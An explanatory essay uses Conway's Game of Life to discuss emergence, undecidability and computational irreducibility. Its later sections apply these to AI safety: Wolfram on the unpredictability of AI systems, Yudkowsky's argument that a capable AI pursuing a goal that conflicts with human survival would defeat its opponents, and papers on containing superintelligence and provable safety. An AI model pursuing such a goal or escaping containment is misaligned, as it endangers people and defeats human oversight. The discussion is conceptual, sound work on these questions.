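Dennett's example is a computer in Life that plays chess against itself, which must be possible because Life is Turing complete. He borrowed William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would take about 10^13 cells. At one millimetre per cell, it would need a screen three kilometres wide, and a viewer far enough away to see all of it would see only a haze. Somebody who suspected that the haze was a chess player could predict it in four ways.

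| What the observer describes | How the observer predicts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Applies the rule to every cell | Nothing |
| Gliders, eaters and guns | Follows the objects and their collisions | Debris left out of the description hits one of them |
| Symbols and machine states | Follows the computer's table of instructions | Debris breaks the machine |
| Chess positions and moves | Looks for the best move | Debris breaks the machine, or the program plays badly |

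Predicting cell by cell is certain, but it means calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. A chess player can work out White's best move in their head. Dennett calls the chess player's method the intentional stance, predicting something by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. People do the same when they expect somebody to duck a flying brick. They don't need to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

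The prediction works only if the observer knows which streams of gliders stand for which moves. With enough freedom to choose this code, an observer could read a game of chess into almost anything. Durand and Róka found this problem with careless definitions of universality. The code therefore has to be simple, and the observer has to fix it before the next move appears.

Dennett's main interest was human beliefs. He argued for a "mild realism" in which beliefs are real because describing people in terms of them predicts what they do. This put him between philosophers who held that beliefs must be definite structures in the brain and those who held that there are no beliefs. He also accepted that two observers could use different patterns in the same data, with different errors, and that both patterns could be real. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that this makes reality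 depend on the observer's interests, so that patterns become little more than useful tools. The objection has some force for beliefs but less for gliders, because the grid alone determines whether predictions about gliders come true, even if an observer can choose whether to think in terms of them.

### Emergence as the need to simulate

Gliders pass Dennett's test for being real, but that does not make them emergent. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines emergence by how a property can be derived. A large-scale property of a system made of small parts is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the starting conditions and the rule by which the parts change, "but only by simulation", meaning by applying the rule over and over. The property depends on the parts because it can be derived this way, and it is autonomous because there is no shorter derivation.

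The path of a lone glider is not weakly emergent by this definition. The glider repeats the same four-generation cycle as long as the grid ahead is empty, so anyone can work out its position after a billion generations without simulating them.

The R-pentomino, on the other hand, is one of Bedau's main examples. He considered whether its population grows for ever. It could, for instance, if the pattern kept sending out gliders, and the only known way to rule this out is to run the pattern until it settles at generation 1,103. No finite run can cover all later generations, so the last step is an argument about repetition, like the one for the lone glider.

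Bedau's other example is whether a starting pattern produces a glider that lasts at least twelve generations within the first hundred. The answer is obvious for an empty board or a board with one glider, but for most random boards the only known way to find out is to run them. Of the two random boards that Bedau showed, one was producing a glider by generation 26 and the other had produced none by generation 115. Under this definition, the same property can be weakly emergent from one starting pattern and not from another, so whether gliders in general are emergent has no single answer.

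Anyone who runs enough random boards can still measure how often gliders appear and state the result as a simple statistical law. This is much of what Bedau means by autonomy. People discover such laws by watching large-scale behaviour, and the detail in a record of every cell would obscure the pattern. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* he developed the point by comparing a glider gun with an irregular heap of debris that happens to send out six gliders. Many different guns would have produced the same stream of gliders, so the presence of a gun explains the stream better than a history of the cells does. The six gliders from the heap have no comparable explanation, because they depend on exactly how the debris was arranged.

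As with gliders, some results of computers in Life are weakly emergent and others are not. Rendell's first Turing machine turns two 1s into four, and anyone who understands its program can derive this without following 165,600 generations. The result is not weakly emergent, because the machine was designed to make that shorter derivation possible. A program's answer would be weakly emergent if nobody could obtain it faster than by running the program.

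Bedau admitted that he knew of no proof that the R-pentomino's fate requires simulation. He thought experience supported the claim well, but that a cleverer derivation could refute it. The definition also doesn't settle whether running a pattern with Hashlife, which skips repeated work, counts as simulation.

Another objection is that too much counts as weakly emergent. Countless arbitrary, uninteresting facts about a Life board seem derivable only by simulation, and perhaps the same is true of a bread knife's ability to cut bread, if one starts from its molecules. Bedau accepted this and thought weak emergence was the rule rather than the exception. He wanted to capture how scientists who study complex systems use the word "emergence", and their task was then to pick out the interesting cases.

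Berenstain thought Bedau's definition was too broad, because under it a board that goes from one random-looking state to another can be as emergent as one that produces gliders. She therefore added a version of Dennett's test. A weakly emergent state must need simulation to derive, and it must also have a description shorter than its bit map. This excludes pure noise, but a sparse board with randomly scattered live cells can also have a shorter description. At the final density that Cornu and Hilhorst found, 2.87 per cent live cells, the description needs only about a fifth as many bits as the bit map, because most of the board is empty. To single out gliders and blocks, the test would have to compare the board with a random one of the same density.

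The philosopher Jessica Wilson raised a more basic objection, which Berenstain discusses. If every large-scale state still reduces to the states of cells, the need to simulate seems to be a fact about what people can work out rather than about the world. Bedau had already argued that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps, because no other derivation exists. If that is true, he is right that it is an objective fact, but it is a fact about derivations and adds nothing to the grid beyond the cells. Some philosophers also dispute whether the need to simulate is enough for emergence, as *Setting the Demons Loose* does.

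### Whether anything in Life goes beyond the rule

The philosopher David Chalmers warned in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006) that people use "emergence" for two quite different ideas and that it is vital to keep them apart. He had set out both in an earlier version, *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). A phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected, given the principles that govern the small scale. It is strongly emergent if facts about it don't follow from the small-scale facts even in principle.

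Chalmers used gliders to show the difference between weak and strong emergence. They are weakly emergent in his sense because someone who knew only the rule of a cellular automaton might never expect them. They are not strongly emergent, because they follow from the rule and the starting pattern after some calculation. The path of a lone glider does not, however, meet Bedau's definition of weak emergence, because it is easy to derive.

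If something is strongly emergent from physics, physics is incomplete and there must be further fundamental laws of nature. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Weak emergence supports the view that physics is complete, because it shows how things that look new and irreducible can follow from simple laws. People who think everything follows from physics can therefore use Life as an example, but it doesn't support the view that some things don't.

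A small change to Life shows what strong emergence would look like. Suppose that whenever five cells formed a glider, the next cell in its path came alive no matter how many live neighbours it had. Somebody who knew only the usual rule would predict that cell wrongly, and would need an extra law that applied to gliders as wholes. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor used variants of Life for a similar purpose in a talk, *Two Concepts of Emergence*. Bedau rejected O'Connor's kind of strong emergence, in which a whole directly influences its own parts, as "uncomfortably like magic" and of no apparent use to science. It would be easy to detect in this modified Life, but the actual rule covers every possible neighbourhood, so no extra law can apply.

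Some dispute that Life lacks strong emergence. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) reports that simple models of a whole board predict its large-scale behaviour well once fitted to simulations, while a model derived from the small-scale rule fails badly. For example, a calculation that treats each cell as live or dead independently of its neighbours predicts that a random board settles with about 37 per cent of its cells live. The true figure is 2.87 per cent, and the calculation is wrong because it ignores how live cells cluster. Applying the same rule to the actual cells, without this approximation, gives the right density every time, so the density does follow from the small scale.

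In *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes argue from the fact that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. This fact limits what general methods can find out, but it is not enough for strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, because he allows deductions from all the small-scale facts throughout space and time. In Life, these facts include the complete history of a pattern's cells, which shows whether the pattern ever stops changing, even if no general method could have determined this in advance.

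### Whether "emergence" explains anything

If nothing in Life goes beyond the rule, "emergent" may describe only our surprise. Chalmers came close to this view as a graduate student. In *Thoughts on emergence* (1990), he called emergence "a psychological property" that depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. He also wanted emergent behaviour to come from simple parts combined in simple ways, which rules out an ordinary computer program because its programmers put the complexity in. By that standard, gliders are better examples of emergence than the computers people have built from them.

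The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence* that the usual definition of emergence, taken literally, applies to everything larger than a quark, so calling intelligence emergent allows no new predictions about minds. People who call it emergent feel that they have learned something, he thought, but they would know just as much if they called it "magical". He accepted the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows, as in the statement that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms according to quantum electrodynamics.

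Some readers answered that calling something emergent does carry information. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* points out that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" tells us more than "consciousness is a phenomenon". A commenter on *Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 post on the same subject, quoted an older reply saying that the word describes a class of explanations. It rules out central control and deliberate design, for example, but doesn't identify which of the remaining explanations is right. Another commenter, defending Yudkowsky, searched for "the power of emergence" and soon found an interview in which a well-known author on the subject called emergence "something magical". This commenter added that people who offer a better definition have introduced a different idea under the old name, so the criticism of the old usage still stands.

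Bedau and Yudkowsky are each right about a different use of the word. In Bedau's sense, calling something emergent is a claim that could be false. The term doesn't apply to the path of a lone glider, which can be predicted without simulating every step, and it wouldn't apply to the R-pentomino if a similar shortcut were found. But it still doesn't explain what happens. The glider moves because neighbour counts bring certain cells to life and kill others over four generations, and someone who has followed those counts learns nothing more about its motion from the word. Yudkowsky's criticism is therefore sound when "emergence" replaces a model, and in Life the model is always available.

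### Whether Life explains anything in nature

A complete explanation of gliders explains something in Life, but it is doubtful that it explains anything outside Life. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, set out what a simulation needs to explain a real phenomenon. They discuss simulations of society in which language models play the people, but the requirements come from the general philosophy of science. Modellers must state which phenomenon they want to explain, define it so that others can recognise it, and then say which parts of the simulation correspond to which parts of the real process.

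Reproducing the phenomenon is not enough to explain it, because many different processes can have the same result. Zhao and colleagues quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. Sliding one along the other multiplies numbers, but it doesn't explain how people multiply.

Life fails the first requirement because it has no target. Conway chose the rule for the behaviour of its patterns, not to match anything observed in nature. A glider crosses a grid somewhat as a bacterium crosses a dish, but nothing in the bacterium corresponds to a dead cell with three live neighbours. Berenstain quotes the philosopher John Symons, who similarly cautioned that simulations with cellular automata offer "qualitative analogies" to natural systems rather than measurable quantities. Any conclusions we draw about nature from such simulations rest entirely on the analogy.

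Defenders of Life usually don't claim that it provides a scientific explanation. *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975), a memo from the files of the AI researcher John McCarthy, proposes Life as a simplified model of the whole world that illustrates some real phenomena without the world's full complexity. Dennett thought every philosophy student should know Life well because it is a source of clear thought experiments. Zhao and colleagues also accept that a simulation can be useful for illustration or exploration, as long as nobody presents it as an account of how something actually happens.

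Life is also a counterexample to the claim that complicated and orderly behaviour on a large scale must come from equally complicated laws on a small scale. Its rule contains nothing about motion, collisions or computing, but gliders travel at a fixed speed, eaters destroy gliders and recover, and some patterns can run any program. A counterexample doesn't have to resemble anything in nature, so it doesn't matter here that Life doesn't model any real system. The computers need a carefully arranged start as well as the rule, but gliders form on most random boards within a hundred generations.

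## Whether behaviour that follows from simple rules can be predicted

Bedau knew of no proof that the R-pentomino's fate could be found only by simulation. But there is a proof that no program can correctly determine, for every finite pattern, whether it will ever die out. This follows from Life's universality, because some finite patterns are computers, and no program can always predict whether a computer will finish its task.

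### No general test for whether a pattern dies out

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. The proof that no program can solve it goes back to Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program H could solve it. Then somebody could write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. If D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way.

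To carry this over to Life, we need a way to turn any program into a pattern that dies out exactly when the program stops. Most computers in Life never die out, because their guns keep firing. Goucher's metacells avoid this problem because they represent a dead cell by empty space. Salo and Törmä credit Goucher with showing that Life can simulate any two-dimensional cellular automaton in this way, with the automaton's empty state as empty space. The argument then takes four steps:

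1. Take any Turing machine and any input, and describe them as a cellular automaton. A row of cells holds the tape symbols, and one of these cells also holds the head and its internal state. All other cells are empty.
2. Add a rule for what happens when the machine stops. The head's cell enters an "erase" state, which spreads to every non-empty neighbour and leaves empty cells behind it.
3. Replace each non-empty cell with a metacell. The result is a finite pattern in Life, and a program can write it out.
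4. If the machine stops, every metacell eventually disappears and the board is empty. If the machine never stops, at least one metacell always remains.

No program can tell whether any given finite pattern dies out, because such a program could solve the halting problem. Nor can any program always tell whether a pattern will ever produce a given object. The proof uses a computing machine built in Life whose last step starts the construction of a still life that never appears while the machine is running. A designer can find a suitable still life because the machine's parts meet in only a limited number of ways.

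Anyone can confirm that a pattern dies out by running it until it does, but running a pattern can't always confirm that it survives, because one that is still alive after a billion generations might die in the next. Only finitely many patterns fit in a square n cells wide, so there is a longest lifetime among those that die out, and any that outlast it will live forever. But no program can calculate that lifetime, or even an upper bound on it, for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any pattern dies out by running it for that long, which would solve the halting problem.

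These results are about all finite patterns at once, so people may still be able to prove what a particular pattern will do. For example, a computer built in Life could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and destroy itself if it found one. A counterexample would be positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. In 1970 nobody knew whether that pattern would die out. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, completed in 1994, established that it never will, which running the pattern could never have shown.

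### Questions that a program can answer, but slowly

Undecidability depends on unlimited space. If a configuration repeats the same n-by-n square across the whole grid, it has at most 2^(n²) possible states. A program can therefore determine its entire future by running it until a state recurs, though this may take an enormous number of generations.

Salo and Törmä used a class of problems called PSPACE to show how hard some questions of this kind are. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, however long the program takes. One example is deciding whether a logical statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z..." is true, where each variable is 0 or 1. This is like working out who wins a game in which two players take turns choosing the values. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a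 fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

| Question about Life | What surrounds the pattern | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does one finite pattern ever turn into another? | Dead cells | Undecidable |
| Does one repeating configuration ever turn into another? | Nothing, since the configuration fills the grid | PSPACE-complete, meaning PSPACE-hard and itself in PSPACE |
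| Can one finite patch ever turn into another of the same shape? | Any cells that make it possible | At least PSPACE-hard |
| Can a finite patch occur arbitrarily late? | Any cells that make it possible | At least PSPACE-hard |

The last two rows are Salo and Törmä's main results on difficulty. They were hard to prove because the surroundings can be chosen freely. Suppose the first patch contains a computer with a question on its tape, and the second contains the same computer with a blank tape and the answer "yes". Someone could choose surroundings that send in gliders to change the answer. Salo and Törmä prevented this by putting a ring of kynnös around each patch. If the ring is still intact at the end, nothing can have crossed it. The first patch can then turn into the second only if the correct answer is "yes".

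For the question about arbitrarily late patches, the computer inside the ring returns to its starting state and begins again if its answer is "yes", and stays in a rejecting state for ever if its answer is "no". The starting patch can therefore occur arbitrarily late only if the answer is "yes". These results set a minimum difficulty, and the questions may be harder. For some one-dimensional automata, no program can always determine which patches can occur arbitrarily late, and nobody knows whether this is also true of Life.

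### Why chaos is a different problem

Chaotic systems such as the weather are usually hard to predict because a small error in measuring the starting state grows until the forecast is useless. People often call Life chaotic too, but measurement error does not explain why it is hard to predict, because a player can know the state of every cell in a finite pattern exactly.

A system can also be chaotic and easy to predict. As a cautionary example, Durand and Róka used a trivial automaton in which each cell copies the cell beside it. It is chaotic by the mathematician Robert Devaney's widely used definition, because a difference that starts far away eventually reaches a given cell. Yet a cell's state after a million generations is simply the starting state of the cell a million places along the row.

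Salo and Törmä proved that Life is not chaotic in Devaney's sense when restricted to configurations that can occur arbitrarily late. Chaos in this sense requires that the system can get from somewhere near any configuration to somewhere near any other. But once a glider has destroyed a patch of kynnös, no configuration with the patch in that place can follow. Life does meet two weaker definitions of chaos because it has gliders. Whether it is sensitive to small changes near every configuration is still unknown.

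Very little has been proved about typical boards, even though simulations give consistent results. Simulated random boards consistently settle at about the same density of live cells, but Salo and Törmä couldn't even rule out a property called generic nilpotence, though they strongly suspect that Life doesn't have it. If Life had this property, any patch could be extended to a larger one that guaranteed that a given cell would eventually stay dead, whatever surrounded the larger patch.

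### Computational irreducibility

Anyone can find the state of a known finite pattern at generation one million by running it. Computational irreducibility concerns whether there is a faster way. *Setting the Demons Loose* quotes the definition from Stephen Wolfram's 2002 book, in which predicting an irreducible system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is the conjecture that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other system's. If it is true, a person or computer trying to predict such a system has no general advantage over it. *Can AI Solve Science?* applies the same reasoning to AI, which Wolfram expects to be equally unable to skip the intermediate steps. The principle is unproven, and people have proved only a few simple automata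 universal.

Taken literally, the definition of an irreducible system is too strict. Nothing outside a six-by-six square can affect its central two-by-two square within two generations. A program could therefore store the result for every possible six-by-six square and use that table to advance a pattern two generations at a time, without computing the generation in between. Larger tables would allow longer jumps. "Irreducible" must therefore mean that no large saving in computation is possible, but the definition doesn't specify how large.

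Part of the idea can nevertheless be proved for Life. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems if they have more time, and it follows that some problems take exponential time whatever program is used. Life can run a program for such a problem, taking a fixed number of generations for each step of the program. Suppose a method could find the state of any cell in any finite pattern at generation t, in a time that grew only as a power of the size of the pattern and the number of digits in t. It would solve those problems faster than is possible, so no such method exists. Some patterns therefore have no very large shortcut, but this doesn't show that the R-pentomino is one of them.

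### How Hashlife skips generations

Hashlife, Gosper's algorithm for running Life quickly, takes the idea of a table much further. Because influence travels at most one cell per generation, an eight-by-eight square determines the contents of its central four-by-four square two generations later.

To find that result, the program divides the eight-by-eight square into nine overlapping four-by-four squares. Each of these determines its central two-by-two square one generation later, and together the nine results form a six-by-six square. The program then divides that square into four overlapping four-by-four squares and repeats the step, which gives the central four-by-four square two generations later.

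The same method works for squares of every size. Doubling the width of the square doubles the number of generations the program can jump, so from a square 1,024 cells wide it can calculate the centre 256 generations later. The program stores each different square once, with its result, and looks up that result whenever the same square appears again anywhere on the board.

Gosper's gun is ideal for this method because its stream of gliders looks much the same everywhere. Each doubling of the jump adds only a few new squares, so a hundred doublings, which cover about 10^30 generations, are practical. On a disordered board, nearly every large square is new, and storing the results can take more time than it saves.

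Computers built in Life fall between these extremes. Hashlife could run Rendell's universal machine so quickly because the machine's guns and memory cells repeat the same motions. The algorithm can skip this repetition, which comes from building a computer out of gliders. It can't always skip the steps of the program the computer is running, because a long calculation may keep producing new arrangements. Hashlife therefore shows that a pattern can run for a huge number of generations and still be easy to predict, but it doesn't refute the claim that some patterns are irreducible.

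### How much irreducibility rules out

The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that irreducibility, however it is interpreted, doesn't make a system unpredictable in any ordinary sense. If irreducibility is understood in terms of the halting problem, it rules out only a single method that works for every case. Scientists could still have many methods that each work for a large group of cases.

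Another interpretation is that an irreducible process has no formula that gives the result directly. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses a bacterium that divides in two each generation to show that lacking a formula is not enough to make a process irreducible. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to find the number after n generations, while a program that doubles the total each generation needs only n steps. Even if nobody had found the formula 2ⁿ, the second program could still predict the result of the first.

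A stricter interpretation requires that no other method's running time grows more slowly as the number of steps increases. But a method whose running time grows faster may still finish sooner when the number of steps is limited. If exact prediction is too slow, an approximation may be good enough. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2006 that some irreducible one-dimensional automata follow simpler, predictable rules when several neighbouring cells are treated as one. For example, grouping cells in this way can turn rule 110, which is universal, into rule 0, under which every cell becomes white.

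Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only if the prediction must cover all cases, extend into the infinite future or be perfectly precise. Scientists don't require any of these. Weather forecasts, for example, can be useful without being perfect, and forecasters are scored on how accurate they are. He applies the same reasoning to theories like Bedau's, which call behaviour emergent if it can only be predicted by simulating it. Everything in nature would be emergent if predictions had to be perfect, but irreducibility wouldn't guarantee that anything is emergent if they only had to meet ordinary scientific standards.

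Life supports much of this. It is easy to predict that about 2.87 per cent of the cells on a large random board will be alive after 20,000 generations, though hard to predict which ones. However, an approximation helps only if it keeps the information that matters. Rule 0 makes every cell white, so a description of rule 110 that follows rule 0 leaves out nearly everything about rule 110. Similarly, if a computer built in Life sends out a glider when its search succeeds, the density of live cells is almost no help in predicting whether that will happen. Irreducibility may still be a serious obstacle to predicting a single rare event of this kind.

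### Wolfram's argument about AI

People who ask whether an AI system is safe are also worried about rare events. Wolfram (2023) argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that even very simple programs can behave in irreducible ways, and that an AI system that makes full use of computation will do so too, so nobody can foresee everything it will do. Rules, training examples and tests can't rule out surprises, because working out all their consequences would itself require irreducible computation. The only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make the system reducible, which means giving up the full power of computation.

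Wolfram imagines an AI system that has passed every test and then faces an earthquake unlike any before it. People will learn what the system does only when the earthquake happens. He writes that nobody could prove the system will never do anything "crazy", for any realistic definition of the word. In his view, even a carefully written constitution for AI would have consequences that its writers didn't expect and wouldn't like. He adds that nobody can prove such things about human leaders either, and that people already live with natural processes they can't fully predict, such as the weather.

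The argument depends on whether AI systems carry out irreducible computation, and in 2023 Wolfram thought that ChatGPT mostly didn't. Its data passed through the network once for each piece of text it produced, which he called shallow computation. Feeding the text back in might make it universal in a formal sense, but he thought this made little difference in practice. That part of the essay is now out of date, because AI systems routinely write long chains of reasoning and run programs. The argument applies to them more directly than it did to ChatGPT then.

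The argument is weaker when it moves from "nobody can foresee everything" to "nobody can guarantee anything important". Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict even when they can't predict the whole. For example, after t generations, no finite pattern in Life can have affected anything more than t cells away, whatever it computes. The argument would have to show that the properties people care about lie outside such pockets. Wolfram gives reasons to doubt that pockets covering those properties will be easy to find, but he has no proof that they don't exist.

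Wolfram also uses irreducibility to argue that no single AI system will dominate all the others in the end, because for any achievement, some possible program exceeds it. This is true of running times, for example, since for any limit, some program runs longer before it stops. But a better program may be possible without anyone having built it, so one system could still be far ahead of its actual rivals. Wolfram allows that things might go differently in the short term.

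### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky answers this kind of argument by saying that people can often predict the outcome of a process without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagined the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky was not good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would have guessed the same move for either. He could still predict that Kasparov would win. Believing that a player is strong means expecting a certain kind of result, and that expectation can be wrong.

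Yudkowsky argues that, similarly, the opponents of a highly capable AI system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival might be surprised by its every step and still be right to expect it to succeed. Why its goal might conflict with human survival is a separate argument.

Yudkowsky and Wolfram discussed AI risk for over four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024. According to the programme's description, MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Wolfram accepted potential risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky feared. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), a listener's blog post, describes Wolfram's remarks on irreducibility as scattered throughout the discussion. It also reports him saying that he had long been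 used to computers being smarter than he was, and that he thought the universe was smarter too.

Another listener's account, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, says the two speakers came closer to a shared question in the second hour. Wolfram suggested that small accidents in training could give a system goals that nobody intended, and they then discussed whether an arbitrary goal would usually be deadly in a very capable system. Wolfram didn't share Yudkowsky's expectation of disaster. He compared the range of possible goals to the range of mollusc shells, where every possible shape might have a place somewhere in the environment. A commenter on the post tentatively suggested that Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on whether AI systems were irreducible, although Wolfram kept returning to the subject.

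The commenter was probably right. The chess argument only works for a system that reliably steers towards a known kind of result and does so better than its opponent. The result is then one of Wolfram's pockets of reducibility, which can be predicted without simulating every step, even if the individual moves are irreducible. For example, an observer who knew that Dennett's chess computer in Life played far better than its opponent could predict the winner without tracking any gliders. But the prediction fails if the system has no stable goal, and knowing that its behaviour is irreducible doesn't tell us whether it has one.

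Unpredictability is also no reason for reassurance. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, skipped the debate but shared another person's live notes on it in *AI 90: The Wall*. In these notes, Wolfram remarks that computation left to itself will mostly do things humans don't care about, as nature does. Mowshowitz saw this as an answer to people who demand an exact account of how AI would cause human extinction. If most possible outcomes are unrelated to what humans care about, someone might reasonably worry without knowing which will happen. That conclusion still needs an argument that such outcomes would be harmful and that training wouldn't steer systems away from them.

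### Rice's theorem and tests for harm

Some researchers have tried to replace Wolfram's informal argument with a proof, using a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what a program computes, rather than of how its code is written. If some programs have the property and others don't, no program can always tell which ones do.

The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. Suppose a program that never produces any output lacks the property, and some program G has it. For any machine M and input x, we can construct a new program that first runs M on x, discards the result and then runs G. If M stops, the new program computes exactly what G computes, so it has the property. If M never stops, the new program never produces any output, so it lacks the property. A reliable test for the property would therefore determine whether M stops on x.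 If the silent program has the property instead, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They considered a program that runs an arbitrary machine on some input and then harms humans. The program does harm if and only if the machine halts, so a test that always determined whether a program would do harm would solve the halting problem. They concluded that no general procedure can recognise and stop every harmful program while letting all the harmless ones run.

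The proof is correct, but it has little to do with intelligence. The harmful program in it need not be clever, and the same argument would show that there is no perfect general test for whether a word processor will ever delete a file. The proof also requires a precise definition of harm, which Wolfram regards as very hard to produce, and it does not make producing one easier.

Real computers also have limited memory, so the halting problem for them is decidable. A computer with one gigabyte of memory and no outside input has at most 2^8,000,000,000 states, so a program that runs for more steps than that must be repeating itself and will never halt. Nobody could wait that long, so the test is impractical. PSPACE-hardness is a better guide because it applies to machines with limited memory and concerns how long an answer would take.

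### Proofs about particular systems

A safety test can approve a program only if it finds a proof of safety and reject everything else, including many safe programs. Undecidability doesn't rule out such a test, because the test doesn't have to give the right answer for every program. In Life, a test could approve exactly those finite patterns that are unchanged after one generation. Such a pattern is a still life, so on an otherwise empty grid it will never die, grow or send out a glider. The test would reject blinkers, even though they are equally harmless.

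Both simple and highly capable patterns can have provable properties. Still lives are easy to check because they do nothing, which fits Wolfram's view that people must give up computing power to get guarantees. But people can also prove how Rendell's universal machine will carry out each step, even though nobody can say in general whether the program on its tape will stop. The proof that Life is undecidable relies on this guarantee, because it works only if the simulated machine never makes a mistake.

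Giving up universality may also matter little in practice. A computer that always switches itself off after 10^100 steps is not universal, but it can finish any computation that anyone could wait for. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Gabriel Melo and colleagues accept that no test can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. They propose building systems from operations already proved to meet the standard, and requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

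A guarantee that a system will stop is much weaker than a guarantee that it will do no harm, since it could do a great deal of harm before stopping. Combining safe operations preserves safety only if the relevant safety property carries over from the parts to the whole. Builders can arrange this for some properties, such as never writing to a certain part of memory, but it is much harder for a property that depends on how people and the rest of the world respond.

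The method also requires somebody to design the system with the proof in mind. Myreen and Carneiro could verify their circuits in Life because each part had a definite function and known timing. Developers of a neural network instead adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour fits the examples, without specifying what each number is for. Undecidability doesn't prevent a proof about one such network, but anyone attempting it would first have to find a structure in those numbers that the proof could use.

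## The argument that simple goals produce complicated and dangerous behaviour

Yudkowsky expects a highly capable AI system to win a conflict with humanity, but that doesn't explain why its goal would cause a conflict in the first place. One explanation starts from Life:

1. Simple rules can have complicated results, as Life shows.
2. An AI system's objective, the quantity its makers build or train it to increase, is a simple rule.
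3. So a simple objective can lead to complicated behaviour.
4. Some of that behaviour would be dangerous.

Step 1 is true if "complicated" means requiring a lot of computation to produce. Steps 2 and 4 are less certain, and Life provides little support for either.

### An exchange about goals and outcomes

The first three steps came up in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Wei Dai had argued there that an agent with complicated values would not necessarily create a complicated future. His example was an alien that has all the values of a typical human but also a much stronger desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", imaginary matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. The alien behaves much like a person as long as it can't satisfy that desire. A superintelligent AI system with the same values would make the universe rather uniform.

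A commenter the others called Tim thought people more often made the opposite mistake of assuming that complicated values had produced a complicated outcome. Tim wrote that having as many offspring as possible is a simple goal that leads to immense diversity, and that the goal of winning at Go has led to elaborate Go-playing programs. Tim saw both as examples of a more basic principle, that extremely simple rules can have extremely complex results, and also cited the R-pentomino.

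Another commenter asked whether Tim meant Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description, because the best outcome under a simple goal has a short description. Tim accepted the measure but rejected the conclusion, arguing that filling the universe with orgasmium would require travel between galaxies, nuclear fusion and the conquest of any civilisations on the way. Others replied that Tim was confusing what is difficult or looks complex with what takes a lot of information to specify, and mentioned the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from a one-line formula. Tim then conceded that the R-pentomino was not a good example of high Kolmogorov complexity, though it was complex in other senses. This was correct, because the rule and the five initial live cells determine everything that follows.

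### How complex the best outcome can be

Tim's critics had a short proof. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of a finite set of outcomes, and a program can score each outcome by how well it meets the goal. A longer program can then list the outcomes, score them all and print the first one with the highest score. With K for Kolmogorov complexity, this gives

K(best outcome) ≤ K(goal) + K(set of outcomes) + a constant

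Here K(goal) is the length of the shortest program that computes the scores, and K(set of outcomes) is the length of the shortest program that lists the outcomes. The constant covers the code that compares the scores.

A square of 100 by 100 cells can be filled in 2^10,000 ways. If the goal is to have as many live cells as possible, the best outcome is a full square, which is simple. If the pattern must also be a still life, the best outcome is much harder to guess, but it still has a short description, because a short program could find it by checking every way of filling the square.

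The bound covers only the first of the best outcomes on the list, and others that tie with it can be far more complex. One commenter gave the example of finding a zero of the sine function. Every whole multiple of pi is a solution, and most of the very large multiples take a long time to write down. Similarly, if the only goal is for the top left cell to be live, 2^9,999 squares satisfy it equally well, and nearly all of them take close to 10,000 bits to describe. The commenter defending the bound accepted this and instead made the weaker claim that no simple problem has only complex solutions.

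Even the weaker claim fails if no program can compute the scores. Suppose the goal is to find the pattern in an n-by-n square that lives longest before dying out. Running a winning pattern until it dies out would give the longest lifetime, and any self-erasing computer in the square that runs longer than that will never stop. Someone who knew which computers stop could run all the programs that stop and write down the first string that none of them prints. No short program can produce that string, so for large n no short program can produce a winning pattern either, even though the goal takes one line to state.

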